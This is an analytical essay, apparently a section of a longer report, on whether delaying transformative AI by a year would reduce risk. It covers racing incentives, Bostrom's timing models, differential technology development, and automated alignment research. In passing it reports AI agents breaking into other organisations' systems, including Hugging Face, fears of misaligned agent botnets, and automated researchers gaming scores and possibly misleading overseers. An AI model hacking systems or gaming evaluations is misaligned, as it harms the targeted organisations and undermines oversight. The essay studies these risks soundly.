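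If Hassabis meant what he said, the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model, because in that game each side does better by racing even when the other has stopped. Someone who would stop if everyone else did is in a situation more like "Trust", where an agreement is much easier to keep because nobody wants to break it as long as the others comply. Amodei's worry about enforcement makes sense in either game, since he can't be sure that his rivals would stop if everyone else did.

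Neither man made a binding offer or said how long he would stop for, who would have to join, or how anyone would check. A month later, Anthropic published a new policy that dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally. In these models, such a pledge gives rivals less reason to stop, because they know the firm will stop whatever they do. But dropping it also gives rivals less reason to expect restraint, unless the firm promises to slow down when they do.

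"Pacing the Frontier", a July open letter from AI company employees, had 1,386 signatories by September. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that would let the world pace AI development. According to Fortune, they didn't ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause". The letter is weak evidence that staff would support stopping now, but it addresses the problem that Amodei raised at Davos. Amodei himself called for pacing in September, and Fudenberg and Koh report that Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon voiced support.

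Governments were less receptive. Before meeting Xi Jinping in September, Donald Trump opposed new rules that could slow AI development, though he said the US authorities could step in if necessary, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). China stressed that advanced systems must stay under human control. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and set up a channel for reporting incidents, but the White House didn't specify in its document which agencies would run the channel or what kinds of incident it would cover.

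*Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (HeadTopics, 2026) reports that Trump also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. In November his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US and China expected to exchange best practices for testing models before release. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks the limited results in September may be close to the most that relations between the countries allow. He thinks America is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. This situation resembles the conditions for "Subversion".

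An incident channel wouldn't tell either country whether the other had slowed down, but it could still help. If each government learned about the other's accidents, their estimates of the danger might move closer together, and large disagreements about danger are one of the main obstacles to stopping.

Developers' actions are harder to interpret than their statements. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused in the summer of 2026, and one may have been responding to the other, but both had also seen their own AI agents break into other organisations' systems, which could have led each to pause independently. Google and Anthropic released models after OpenAI stopped again in September, but those models were probably too far along to be a response, and even a rival that meant to cooperate might have caught up first. Anthropic gave up its unilateral pledge in February, yet by the end of November it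 was delaying its next model without any promise that others would do the same. A company's stated policy is therefore a poor guide to whether it will slow down.

### When the belief makes itself true

"The others will go on regardless" describes rivals well if they think the danger is small or expect to gain a great deal by overtaking. For example, B will sprint if it would lose only 100 points in a disaster, no matter how much A reassures it. The description also fits rivals that can't see that anyone has slowed down, since they have nothing to respond to.

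In other cases, the belief that rivals will go on is part of the reason they do. Consider again the two evenly matched countries, in a winner-takes-all race with low uncertainty. By Roussel and colleagues' formula, if losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good, pausing is the better choice for each country only if it is at least 79% sure the other will pause too. That threshold falls to 31% if losing control is four times as bad, and to 13% if it is six times as bad.

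Suppose the loss is as large as the gain from four safe wins, and each country thinks there is a 20% chance that the other will pause. Both race, and each takes the other's racing as proof that it was right. If each had put the chance at 40%, both would have paused and felt equally vindicated. The danger, the technology and the countries' aims are the same in both cases.

The more rivals a company has, the harder it is to be confident that all of them will match its slowdown. If it has four rivals, and each independently has a 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all four will is only 66%. Doubts about one reckless company can therefore keep several cautious ones racing, even if the cautious ones would all be willing to stop together.

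While everyone is racing, a developer can't tell which rivals would slow down if it did. It could test this by announcing that it will slow down for several months, letting outside evaluators confirm that it has, and saying in advance that it will speed up again unless rivals follow. If none do, it will have lost some of its lead but will have better evidence about its rivals.

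## If the whole field moved by a year, what would be gained and lost?

If the rivals do follow and every developer reaches transformative AI a year later, replaceability no longer applies, because no developer can say that another would have built it anyway. Safety researchers get an extra year to work. But for that year, people also keep dying of diseases that AI might have helped to cure, and the world's other dangers persist.

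### What the year costs

About 170,000 people die every day, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). That is about 62 million a year. If transformative AI went well and led to cures for nearly everything that kills people, a year's delay could cause up to that many extra deaths. If the cures took a decade to reach everyone, the extra deaths would come later, but there would be about as many of them, because the delay would push the whole process back by a year.

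People who want to slow AI down also see the harm in delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slower progress, but he also writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

Those who survive the year get the other benefits of AI a year late. Their loss depends on how long they would have had to enjoy those benefits. Someone with 20 years left to live loses a twentieth of that time, while someone whom AI would keep alive for centuries loses hardly any of it.

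A delay could also lower the chance that transformative AI kills everyone. There are about 8.3 billion people, so lowering that chance by one percentage point saves 83 million lives on average. For someone who counts only deaths among people now alive, a year's delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by about three-quarters of a percentage point. Anyone who also cares about future generations should accept a smaller reduction.

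### When does waiting make the world safer?

This count leaves out other things that could go wrong while the world waits. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished state risks, which build up year by year like the danger of nuclear war, from step risks, which come from making a transition, however long the world waits before it. Building the first superintelligence is a step risk, because most of the danger comes during or just after the transition.

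A year's delay lowers the step risk if people use the time well, but it adds a year of state risk:

total risk = 1 − (chance of surviving the wait × chance of surviving the transition)

Suppose a year of safety research lowers the step risk from 20% to 18%. If there is a 0.5% chance that something else destroys civilisation during that year, the total risk falls from 20% to 18.4%. If the chance is 3%, the total rises to 20.5%, and it would have been safer not to wait. So a delay lowers total risk only if the step risk falls by more than the state risk that accumulates. (The exact break-even here is 2.4% rather than 2%, because a disaster during the wait changes nothing in the cases where AI would have caused one anyway.)

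In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) tried to estimate both the gains and the losses. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something about as bad and as permanent. He also guessed that each further year of alignment research would lower this chance by about one percentage point.

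For the other dangers, McAleese used estimates from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. Ord put all natural risks, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about 1 in 10,000 per century, and nuclear war and climate change at about 1 in 1,000 each. McAleese's total for state risks is 0.003% a year, about 300 times less than the gain from a year of alignment research. He thinks that if those were the only other dangers, the world could wait 1,000 years without much state risk building up.

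Other new technologies are more dangerous. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other human-made risks besides AI add up to about 8% over the century, close to his 10% for AI. Spread evenly, the 8% is 0.08 percentage points a year, about a twelfth of what McAleese expects from a year of alignment research. On these numbers a year's delay is clearly worthwhile, and would remain so even if alignment research were only a tenth as productive as McAleese guessed.

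But the danger from other technologies probably isn't spread evenly. If somebody is about to make it easy to build a devastating virus, the next year could be far more dangerous than the average one, and a well-aligned superintelligence might have been able to help. McAleese therefore thinks that speeding AI up could lower total risk if these other dangers are high or rising. (Which technologies a year would reorder is a separate matter.)

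He also describes ways waiting could make AI itself more dangerous. As computing power gets cheaper, more organisations can afford to build superintelligence, including small ones with no safety team. A war, or just worse relations between great powers, could make governments race harder and cooperate less. Alignment research may also have diminishing returns, so a tenth year of delay would help less than the first. One of his factors favours waiting, because genetically enhanced researchers might be better at alignment than anyone alive today, but they couldn't grow up within a year.

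McAleese's figure for state risk leaves out the AI systems that already exist. By September 2026 Amodei was worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Such an attack would be far less serious than extinction, but the risk of one means that waiting a year in 2027 could be more dangerous than waiting a year in 2022. This danger grows more slowly if developers stop making their systems more capable during the delay, but it may grow quickly if they keep releasing systems just short of transformative AI.

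### Counting only people alive today

Most writing on AI risk gives great weight to future generations, which makes even a small reduction in the risk of extinction worth a long wait. Bostrom's 2026 paper instead takes a "person-affecting" view, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. These people will all die if nothing changes, so he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

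He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. A 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years on average, slightly more than the 40 they have. By this arithmetic, people alive today should accept a 97% chance that AI kills them all.

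Never building superintelligence is an unusual proposal, though, and the comparison changes if people can wait for the technology to become safer. Bostrom's next model assumes that safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe by a fixed proportion each year, while people face a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year from other causes. In words, it is worth waiting while the yearly fall in catastrophe risk outweighs the yearly chance of dying first. More exactly:

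wait while: yearly fall in catastrophe risk > (yearly chance of dying × chance that a launch would go well) − 1/1,400

The chance of dying during the wait counts only if the launch would have gone well, since otherwise the person would have died anyway. The last term counts as a gain the year people live while waiting, one year out of a possible 1,400.

Suppose the risk starts at 20% and safety research lowers it by 10% a year, so that it would be 18% after one year. The risk initially falls at a rate of 2.1 percentage points a year. The loss from waiting is 2.5% × 80%, minus 0.07%, or about 1.9 points a year, so waiting is worthwhile at first. As the risk falls, the gain from waiting shrinks because there is less risk left to remove, and the loss grows because people who die before AI arrives miss a better chance of a good outcome. The gain and loss are equal, at about 2 points a year each,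 when the risk reaches 18.6%. This happens after 8.1 months, which matches the figure in Bostrom's table.

What would a delay of exactly one year do? In the same model, it would raise average life expectancy from 1,120 years to 1,120.6. This is about as close as a calculation can come to showing that the date hardly matters. But the result changes a great deal with the starting risk and the rate of safety progress. The table shows how many years a one-year delay would add to or take from the average person's life expectancy, by Bostrom's assumptions:

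| Risk of catastrophe now | Safety improves by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −31 | −25 | +2 |
| 20% | −24 | +1 | +110 |
| 50% | −9 | +52 | +325 |

The best length of delay also depends on the starting risk and on how fast safety improves. If safety improves by 10% a year, Bostrom finds that people should launch at once when the risk is 5% but wait 9.4 years when it is 50%. With a starting risk of 20%, they should launch at once if safety improves by only 1% a year, wait 2.6 years if it improves by 50%, and wait 9.5 months if it improves by 99%. The longest waits come when the risk is high and falls slowly but steadily, because very slow progress makes waiting pointless and very fast progress soon removes most of the risk.

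How people value their future years also matters. With a starting risk of 20% and safety improving by 10% a year, Bostrom gets these results:

| How the calculation values future years | Best wait |
|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8.1 months |
| Later years count for less, at 3% a year | 2.6 years |
| Later years count for less, and life after superintelligence is twice as good | None |
| The same, but each further year of life adds less than the one before | 1.1 years |

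Discounting lengthens the wait in the second row because most of the benefit of superintelligence lies centuries away, so missing it matters less. But if life would also be much better straight away, an impatient person wants that improvement to begin soon. None of these assumptions is obviously right, and reasonable choices among them change the answer by more than two years.

### How much does the model overstate the cost?

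Bostrom assumes a death rate that is too high for judging a short delay. If everyone had a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, more than 200 million people would die annually, over three times the real number. He chose a constant rate that leaves people with 40 years on average, but in reality people mostly die at the end of those years. The difference matters less over several decades, but the actual chance of dying in a single year is about 0.75%. With that figure, a year's delay in his 20% case adds about 20 years to average life expectancy instead of 0.6.

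The best wait also depends on how many years of life superintelligence would add. If it gave people only 20 more years, so that they lived for 60 more on average, the same formula gives a best wait of nearly 11 years instead of 8.1 months, even with Bostrom's high death rate. Much of the urgency comes from assuming that AI will defeat ageing before anything else does. Bostrom shows that people should wait longer if ordinary medicine greatly lowers death rates, but he doesn't estimate how likely this is.

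These corrections weaken his basic result but don't overturn it. A delay that brings no extra safety is still bad for people alive today, and if the risk is already low, even a delay that improves safety can be too long. But a one-year delay is a much smaller loss than his main table indicates.

### Objections to counting this way

In a comment on Bostrom's paper, Jan Kulveit objected that it ignores most of what existing people care about, such as their children having happy lives, the world not ending, and perhaps living in a world they understand. He also thought the surgery comparison left out the patient's right to refuse. Bostrom replied that the paper does discuss concern for relatives, which can favor either an earlier or a later arrival, since people love their parents as well as their children. He also said that someone can work out the consequences of an operation without deciding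 who should have the final say.

That reply reasonably addresses concern about relatives, but it works less well for people who simply don't want humanity to end. Bostrom left this for a separate analysis. He also said that he regards the person-affecting view as only one part of a more plausible view of ethics.

Another commenter argued that earlier generations, reasoning the same way, would have gambled humanity's survival on tenuous chances of immortality. Under the model, a gamble is worth taking only if it has about a 3% chance of success or better, but that is still a very low threshold when everyone's life is at stake. Bostrom also allows the probability of catastrophe to be read as the fraction of people who die. The same arithmetic would then justify killing 97% of humanity for certain if the other 3% went on to live for 1,400 years, which hardly anyone would accept.

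Even the best wait in the model can leave the risk very high. If the risk starts at 99% and falls by 1% a year, the best wait is 35.5 years, and the launch then has a 69% chance of ending in catastrophe. A person who wanted to save humanity for its own sake would wait much longer.

Bostrom points out that, among people alive today, the old, the sick and the very poor have more to gain from an early launch, and that giving priority to the worst off would shorten the best delay. But Haggstrom, who is 58, does not want to hurry, and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. In *full speed ahead*, he reads Bostrom's paper as mostly favouring a rush and calls accelerationism "abhorrent" in the present circumstances.

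Bostrom warns that his numbers don't by themselves support any policy, because they treat the date as if someone could freely choose it. A real pause could move AI work to less careful countries or into secret military projects. It could lead to rules that add paperwork without making anything safer, or turn into a permanent ban. It could also come too early, so that people decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. A full comparison would have to add these harms, which come from how people bring about the delay, to the 62 million deaths.

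He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, including the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation. More important here, he leaves out all future generations. How much a one-year shift matters to them depends on whether its effects last.

### When is a year worth most?

Developers could delay transformative AI 12 months by pausing now, with the systems they have, or later, with systems that are nearly transformative. Researchers would spend the extra year on very different things in each case.

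Bostrom thinks a year of safety research is worth more after artificial general intelligence exists than before. Until then, researchers have to guess which designs will matter and study weaker systems. Once it exists, they can test the actual system under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. He expects rapid progress at first, as they find the easiest improvements, and much slower progress after that.

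In several of his scenarios, risk falls by 5% a year before the system exists. Once it exists, risk falls at an annual rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, and 5% for five years after that. If the risk starts at 20%, an extra year before the system exists lowers it to 19%, while an extra year immediately afterward lowers it to about 11%. A second year after the system exists lowers it by only a little more than one percentage point.

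This explains Bostrom's advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, artificial general intelligence is five years away and the risk is 20%. Bostrom calculates that if people could choose when to finish the system and when to launch it, they should finish it immediately, then wait 1.3 years to launch it. The launch would still come 3.7 years earlier than if they took the full five years and didn't pause. The best pauses in his scenarios typically begin when the system is ready and last from a few months to a few years.

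Part of the benefit of waiting at that point is what developers learn. Bostrom also models developers who test the system as they work and launch early if it keeps passing. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 years to about 3 and lowers the risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the average wait by two years but slightly raises the risk. So developers who can test a system shouldn't fix the length of a pause in advance.

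Amodei makes a similar case from experience. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because people didn't know what to do with the time. The models of that year couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anyone in a sophisticated way, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal. As the head of an AI company, Amodei has an interest in concluding that the right time to slow down had not arrived until now, but McAleese gave much the same reason in 2022, arguing that researchers can be more confident they are studying the kind of system that will matter as superintelligence gets closer.

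*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an October 2026 paper, models a lab that learns about safety while it develops AI. A more capable model can make safety research more productive, and more of what the lab learns carries over to the next model. That supports the advice to hurry first, but a lab that hurries passes through earlier dangers with less protection, and a late pause can't undo a disaster that has already happened.

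Developers would also have to recognise the right moment and be able to stop. If systems improve quickly because AI is doing the research, the most valuable few months could pass before anyone agrees they have begun. Bostrom says one front-runner could use up its lead on extra precautions, but a lead of a few months isn't long enough for a year's delay. Delaying by a year at the end therefore requires an agreement, and negotiators can't count on reaching one in the last few weeks. An earlier slowdown might be worth having even if the research done during it is less useful, because companies would learn how to pause together and evaluators would learn how to check them.

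### One or two years, or many?

In September 2026, Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time to advance alignment. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would also use the time to improve testing and to understand what happens inside the models. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for slowing down but rejected a stop or pause as "infeasible and undesirable", and added that the right choices could make the risks "very small".

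Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project writes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown. He doesn't think researchers are a year or two away from knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence, even if AI speeds up the safety work.

Part of this dispute is about how much risk reduction is enough. Halving a 20% risk in two years would require the risk to fall by 29% a year. Cutting it to 1% in that time would require a fall of 78% a year. At Bostrom's moderate rate of 10% a year, reaching 1% would take 28 years. Two years could therefore greatly reduce the risk, as Amodei says, and still not make it very small, as Lifland says.

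The measures that companies are discussing would delay AI progress by much less than a year. Amodei suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Lifland modelled this rule, assuming that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, and predicts that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day version would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four if the company kept to it throughout. Its six-week postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

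These are medians from one group's model and are very uncertain, but they suggest that moving the date by a year is a lot to ask. A developer could announce several costly measures and still move it by only a few months.

### How fast does safety improve?

All of these calculations depend on how much a year of work lowers the risk, and there is much less evidence for this than for the number of people who die each year. McAleese's one percentage point a year is a guess. Bostrom tries rates from 0% to 99% a year without claiming that any of them is correct. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* fits a "safety yield", but the fit is based on what amounts to a 12-month pause at the start, during which computing power stays constant. A lab that waits usually has more computing power when it resumes, so its path after the pause also changes.

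Past incidents don't settle the matter either. The attack on Hugging Face in July showed that OpenAI's agents could behave very badly, but one incident can't show whether safety methods are getting better. Even a count of incidents over several years could mislead. If models misbehaved as often in 2026 as in 2025, safety research might have achieved nothing, or it might have achieved a lot while the models became much harder to control. During a pause, models would become harder to control more slowly, or not at all, so what matters is how quickly researchers could make a model of fixed ability safer. Outside evaluators could study this by retesting the same model every few months and recording which failures its developer had fixed, though they would still have to judge how those failures relate to the risk of a catastrophe.

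Deciding whether a one-year delay is worthwhile takes less precision than choosing the best date. Suppose that successful AI would let people live for 1,400 years, that the present death rate holds, and that the delay has no harmful side effects. If the risk of catastrophe is 50%, the delay benefits people alive today as long as safety improves by more than about 0.6% a year, which is less than the 2% implied by McAleese's guess. The required improvement rises to about 2.7% a year if the risk is 20%, and to 13% if it is 5%. At 5%, it is much harder to be confident that the delay would be worth 62 million deaths.

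## Which other developments would a year put ahead of transformative AI?

Whether a one-year delay makes AI safer depends on what else people finish during it. Suppose transformative AI would arrive in October 2029 and a reliable test for deceptive models in March 2030. If AI alone is delayed by a year, the test arrives seven months before it. If the test wasn't due until 2045, the delay would leave the world almost as unprepared as before. On this view, moving the date matters only when it lets some safeguard arrive before transformative AI instead of after it.

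### A preferred order

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom doubted that anyone could stop a technology with large commercial potential, since no ban would be completely effective. But he thought people could affect how fast technologies develop, and perhaps the order in which they arrive. He called for "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biotechnology, the aim would be to have vaccines, sensors and protective gear before anyone develops new biological weapons.

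Bostrom argued that superintelligence should arrive before advanced nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, which someone might use to make self-replicating weapons. A superintelligence could help people develop defences against those weapons quickly, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. He allowed a possible exception if the best route to superintelligence is to copy human brains into computers, which nanotechnology would make much easier. In the section of *Superintelligence* on the "preferred order of arrival", Bostrom also expects superintelligence to virtually eliminate natural risks such as asteroids and supervolcanoes.

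In 2002, Bostrom treated the dangers of superintelligence as something people would have to face sooner or later. That is true, but the size of those dangers depends on what people have ready by then. Someone can agree that superintelligence should come before nanotechnology and still want alignment methods and biological defences to come before superintelligence. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. If governments waited until the discovery to respond, they would have to try to confiscate the world's glass. He thinks some protections against such inventions would have to be in place beforehand. He also counts institutional designs as technologies, so the order in which technologies should arrive includes laws and treaties.

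Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, propose that governments and research funders influence the order in which technologies arrive. They model this on climate policy, which advances low-emission technologies ahead of the ones they replace. To do the same elsewhere, people have to foresee what a technology will do and be able to change when it arrives relative to others. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible. This is harder when people can build a safeguard only from the dangerous technology itself, as when making an antidote requires the poison, because slowing the technology then slows the safeguard too.

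For any one safeguard, what matters is a difference between two dates:

gap = safeguard's date − field's date

A negative gap means that the safeguard arrives before transformative AI. If all of civilisation's progress is delayed by a year, the gap and the order of arrival stay the same. Delaying AI alone by a year reduces the gap by a year, and so does bringing the safeguard forward by a year. A developer whose own one-year delay would set the field back by only three months might therefore do more good by using its staff and chips to bring a safeguard forward by six months.

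### The calendar and the models

Some developments would carry on if AI progress stopped, and others would stop with it.

| What drives it | Development | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The calendar | Laws with fixed start dates | The EU's AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply |
| The calendar | Elections | The US elects its next president on 7 November 2028 |
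| The calendar | Chip plants | TSMC started building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and began volume production in late 2024 |
| AI capability | Safety research that needs capable models | Claude Opus 4.8 searched for alignment methods in a study from August 2026 |
| AI capability | Public alarm after incidents | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 |
| AI capability | AI-assisted defence | Anthropic gave cyber defenders access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 |
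| Both | Vaccines | Moderna designed its Covid vaccine in January 2020, and US regulators authorised it that December |
| Both | International agreements | The US and China agreed on an AI incident channel in September 2026, when their leaders met after a summer of AI incidents |

A year's delay would put different developments ahead of transformative AI depending on the original arrival date. If transformative AI slips from June 2027 to June 2028, it arrives after the European deadline but under the same American president. If it slips from June 2028 to June 2029, it arrives under the winner of the 2028 presidential election. Legislatures can postpone deadlines, so the European date could move. The extra year could also make AI less safe, because a new chip plant could help a less careful developer and a new government might care less about AI risk than the old one.

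A year's delay would not put developments that depend only on AI capability ahead of transformative AI. If people will take the danger seriously only after a model of a certain ability does something frightening, building that model a year later also delays the alarm by a year. But an incident that has already happened can keep affecting politics during a pause. Lawmakers could spend 2027 responding to the attack of July 2026, even if no model improved.

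More capable AI leads to better AI-assisted defences only if somebody chooses to build them. Fist, Burga and Hwang point out in *Preparing for Launch* that AI doesn't automatically solve the most important problems first or neutralise the risks it creates. An extra year with today's models would help defenders if someone funded the defensive work, but without that funding it might help attackers just as much.

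Vaccine development can combine the two kinds of progress. Moderna took days to design its COVID-19 vaccine and most of a year to test and authorise it. Better AI could shorten the design stage, but trials would still have to run long enough to see which volunteers fall ill. If AI progress had stopped for a year in January 2020, the vaccine would have arrived at about the same time.

### How often would a year change the order?

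Nobody knows how large the gap is for any important safeguard, but it is possible to work out how often a year would close it. Suppose that the gap follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of four years. The safeguard is then equally likely to be early or late, and about two-thirds of the time it arrives within four years of transformative AI. If AI alone slips by a year, the order changes whenever the safeguard would have been less than a year late:

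chance of reordering = Φ(1/4) − Φ(0) ≈ 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10

Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below x standard deviations. So a one-year delay puts the safeguard first in about 10% more cases.

If half of the safeguard's progress depends on AI progress, people get only six months' worth of work on it done during the year. The gap then shrinks by six months, and the effect is about half as large. The spread matters more:

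| Standard deviation of the gap | Safeguard doesn't depend on AI progress | Half of its progress does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34% | 19% |
| 4 years | 10% | 5% |
| 10 years | 4% | 2% |

When the uncertainty is narrow, delaying AI by a year is likely to change which comes first only if the two expected dates are close together. Suppose the safeguard is expected three years after AI. If the standard deviation of that gap is one year, the delay raises the safeguard's chance of coming first from 0.1% to 2.3%. If it is four years, the chance rises from 23% to 31%. Someone who is confident that the safeguard is several years behind should therefore expect a one-year delay to have little effect on the order, while someone who is unsure should expect a larger effect.

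If only the leader loses a year and the field slips by three months, the chance that a safeguard with a four-year spread moves ahead of AI falls to about 2.5%. The chance that at least one of many safeguards does so is higher. If five safeguards each had an independent 10% chance, at least one would move ahead about 41% of the time. Delay can also move dangers ahead of AI. A year that lets a new biological defence arrive first might do the same for a new biological weapon, so whether the delay is worthwhile depends on the balance between state risk and step risk.

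Counting only the cases where a delay changes the order also leaves out those where the safeguard still comes late, but by a year less. Bostrom describes vulnerabilities as opening when a dangerous technology appears and closing when people can protect themselves against it. If the gap between the two has a four-year spread centred on zero, the world is vulnerable for an average of about 19 months, counting zero whenever the safeguard comes first. A one-year delay cuts that average to about 14 months. All five months of that reduction matter if the danger accumulates for as long as the world is unprotected, but if nearly all of it comes at the moment of transition, it matters only whether the safeguard comes first.

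Transformative AI might also produce the missing developments itself. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom expected superintelligence to bring explosive progress in every scientific and technological field. If it made research ten times faster, a defence against pandemics that was still two years away would arrive in about ten weeks, so it might not matter much that the AI came first. The same reasoning fails for alignment, because people would have to trust a system to solve alignment before they knew how to align it.

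### Does safety research need better AI?

The share of safety work that depends on AI progress is the hardest number in this calculation to estimate. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested how much of the work AI can already do. It used ten failures that researchers know how to measure, such as deception, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards).

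For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the literature and proposing and testing ways to train a small open-weight model. Each attempt got about half an hour on one chip. The agents were told which test scores they had to improve but never saw the questions. They weren't allowed to copy a stronger model's behaviour, and an evaluator disqualified any method that clearly damaged the small model's general abilities.

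The agents made progress on all ten failures. According to Anthropic, where some of the work took place, they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. Their best methods also raised scores on a test the agents hadn't been told about, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 safety researchers up to eight hours each to devise a method. On average, the agents passed the best human proposal after 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while six researchers' proposals closed 20% on average. Anthropic puts the agents only 20% ahead of the best human proposal, though. Each researcher also had just one attempt and couldn't revise it after seeing the result, whereas the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues say it isn't a direct comparison. But the agents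 cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150, so a developer could afford many more attempts by agents.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align a model more capable than itself, an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours it raised the model's score on an automated audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise the model's score on that same audit, so the result may overstate how well-behaved the model had become.

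The models of 2023 couldn't have done this work, but developers would still have Opus 4.8 during a pause. They could keep thousands of such agents working on safety for a year without the models they were trying to align becoming more capable. Only research that needs models nobody has built yet would have to wait, so the study is a better argument for pausing now than for carrying on.

The argument also concerns the easy part of the problem. All ten failures already had tests, and Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the improvements would survive further training on other tasks. They expect some harder failures to show up only when an agent works for days at a time. Each experiment on those failures would take days instead of half an hour, and alignment could improve more slowly than capability. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to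 try to get a higher score by chance.

An agent can mislead people without cheating. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry that agents could produce convincing research with systematic errors that neither humans nor AI notice. Many results in alignment research are hard to check, so developers could believe that a safeguard had arrived before the next model when it hadn't. Something like this has already happened on a small scale. After its models broke into other organisations' systems, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release tests had given no warning of misalignment that severe.

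### Was the early research wasted?

In an online debate in 2023, one critic guessed that OpenAI had brought both ChatGPT-like systems and AGI forward by three to seven years, leaving researchers that much less time to work on alignment. The reply, similar to Amodei's 2023 case against a pause, was that researchers would have wasted most of those years. Many of them pictured an AI as something like a computer program pursuing a fixed goal, and language models turned out to be quite different.

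The critic accepted that the time that matters runs from when researchers can make real headway to when AGI arrives. Bringing language models forward lengthens that period only if AGI comes forward by less. If AGI always comes about 15 years after language models, bringing both forward by five years leaves the period at 15 years. If OpenAI had brought language models forward by five years and AGI by two, it would have added three years. The critic guessed that the two dates mostly move together.

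Society's preparations might follow the same pattern. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, reconstructs an argument from Bostrom's book for starting AI research early. The argument is that society will prepare seriously only after a large research effort is under way. An effort that starts earlier has less existing technology to build on, so it takes longer to succeed and leaves more time to prepare.

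Both arguments concern when the useful period begins. Whatever their merits in 2010 or 2023, that period has now begun, since researchers have capable models to study and governments are holding talks about superintelligence. Neither argument is a reason to oppose a delay today, which would make the period longer by postponing its end.

### What can't be hurried

Some safeguards would take time to develop even with unlimited AI labour. Some ideas in alignment theory depend on earlier ones, so extra researchers can't start on a step until someone has finished the one before it. The automated researchers also relied on earlier ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on a single approach that human researchers had published in 2023. Their score fell from 29.4% to 20.7% without the literature review, though Chen and colleagues ran each version only once. However, giving them a human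 researcher's idea to start from did not change their performance, so the published literature may already have contained the help they needed.

Institutions are harder to speed up. AI can draft a treaty in a minute, but each side still has to decide whether to trust the other, and much of that judgment comes from watching what the other side does over months or years. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a thought experiment in which all the discoveries of the last century, including penicillin, the atomic bomb and DNA's structure, arrive within a decade. At that speed, a law that took three years to pass would come into force after 30 years' worth of technological change. A calendar year would therefore be far more useful to a legislature before such an acceleration than during it.

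The best argument that a year could matter a great deal is that some developments probably can't catch up after transformative AI arrives, such as a verification system that inspectors have tested or an agreement that rival governments have kept for a year. Research that AI can do may well catch up, so the year is worth most if people spend it on verification and agreements.

### Why a year isn't an eighth of eight years

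Larger shifts in the date affect much more than just which safeguards are ready. Forethought compared worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, 2035 and 2045. The percentages below are personal guesses that assume AI itself doesn't take over. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let one country dominate the rest.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | One of today's leading US companies | Probably the US, perhaps through a new company or a government project | The US or China, about equally likely |
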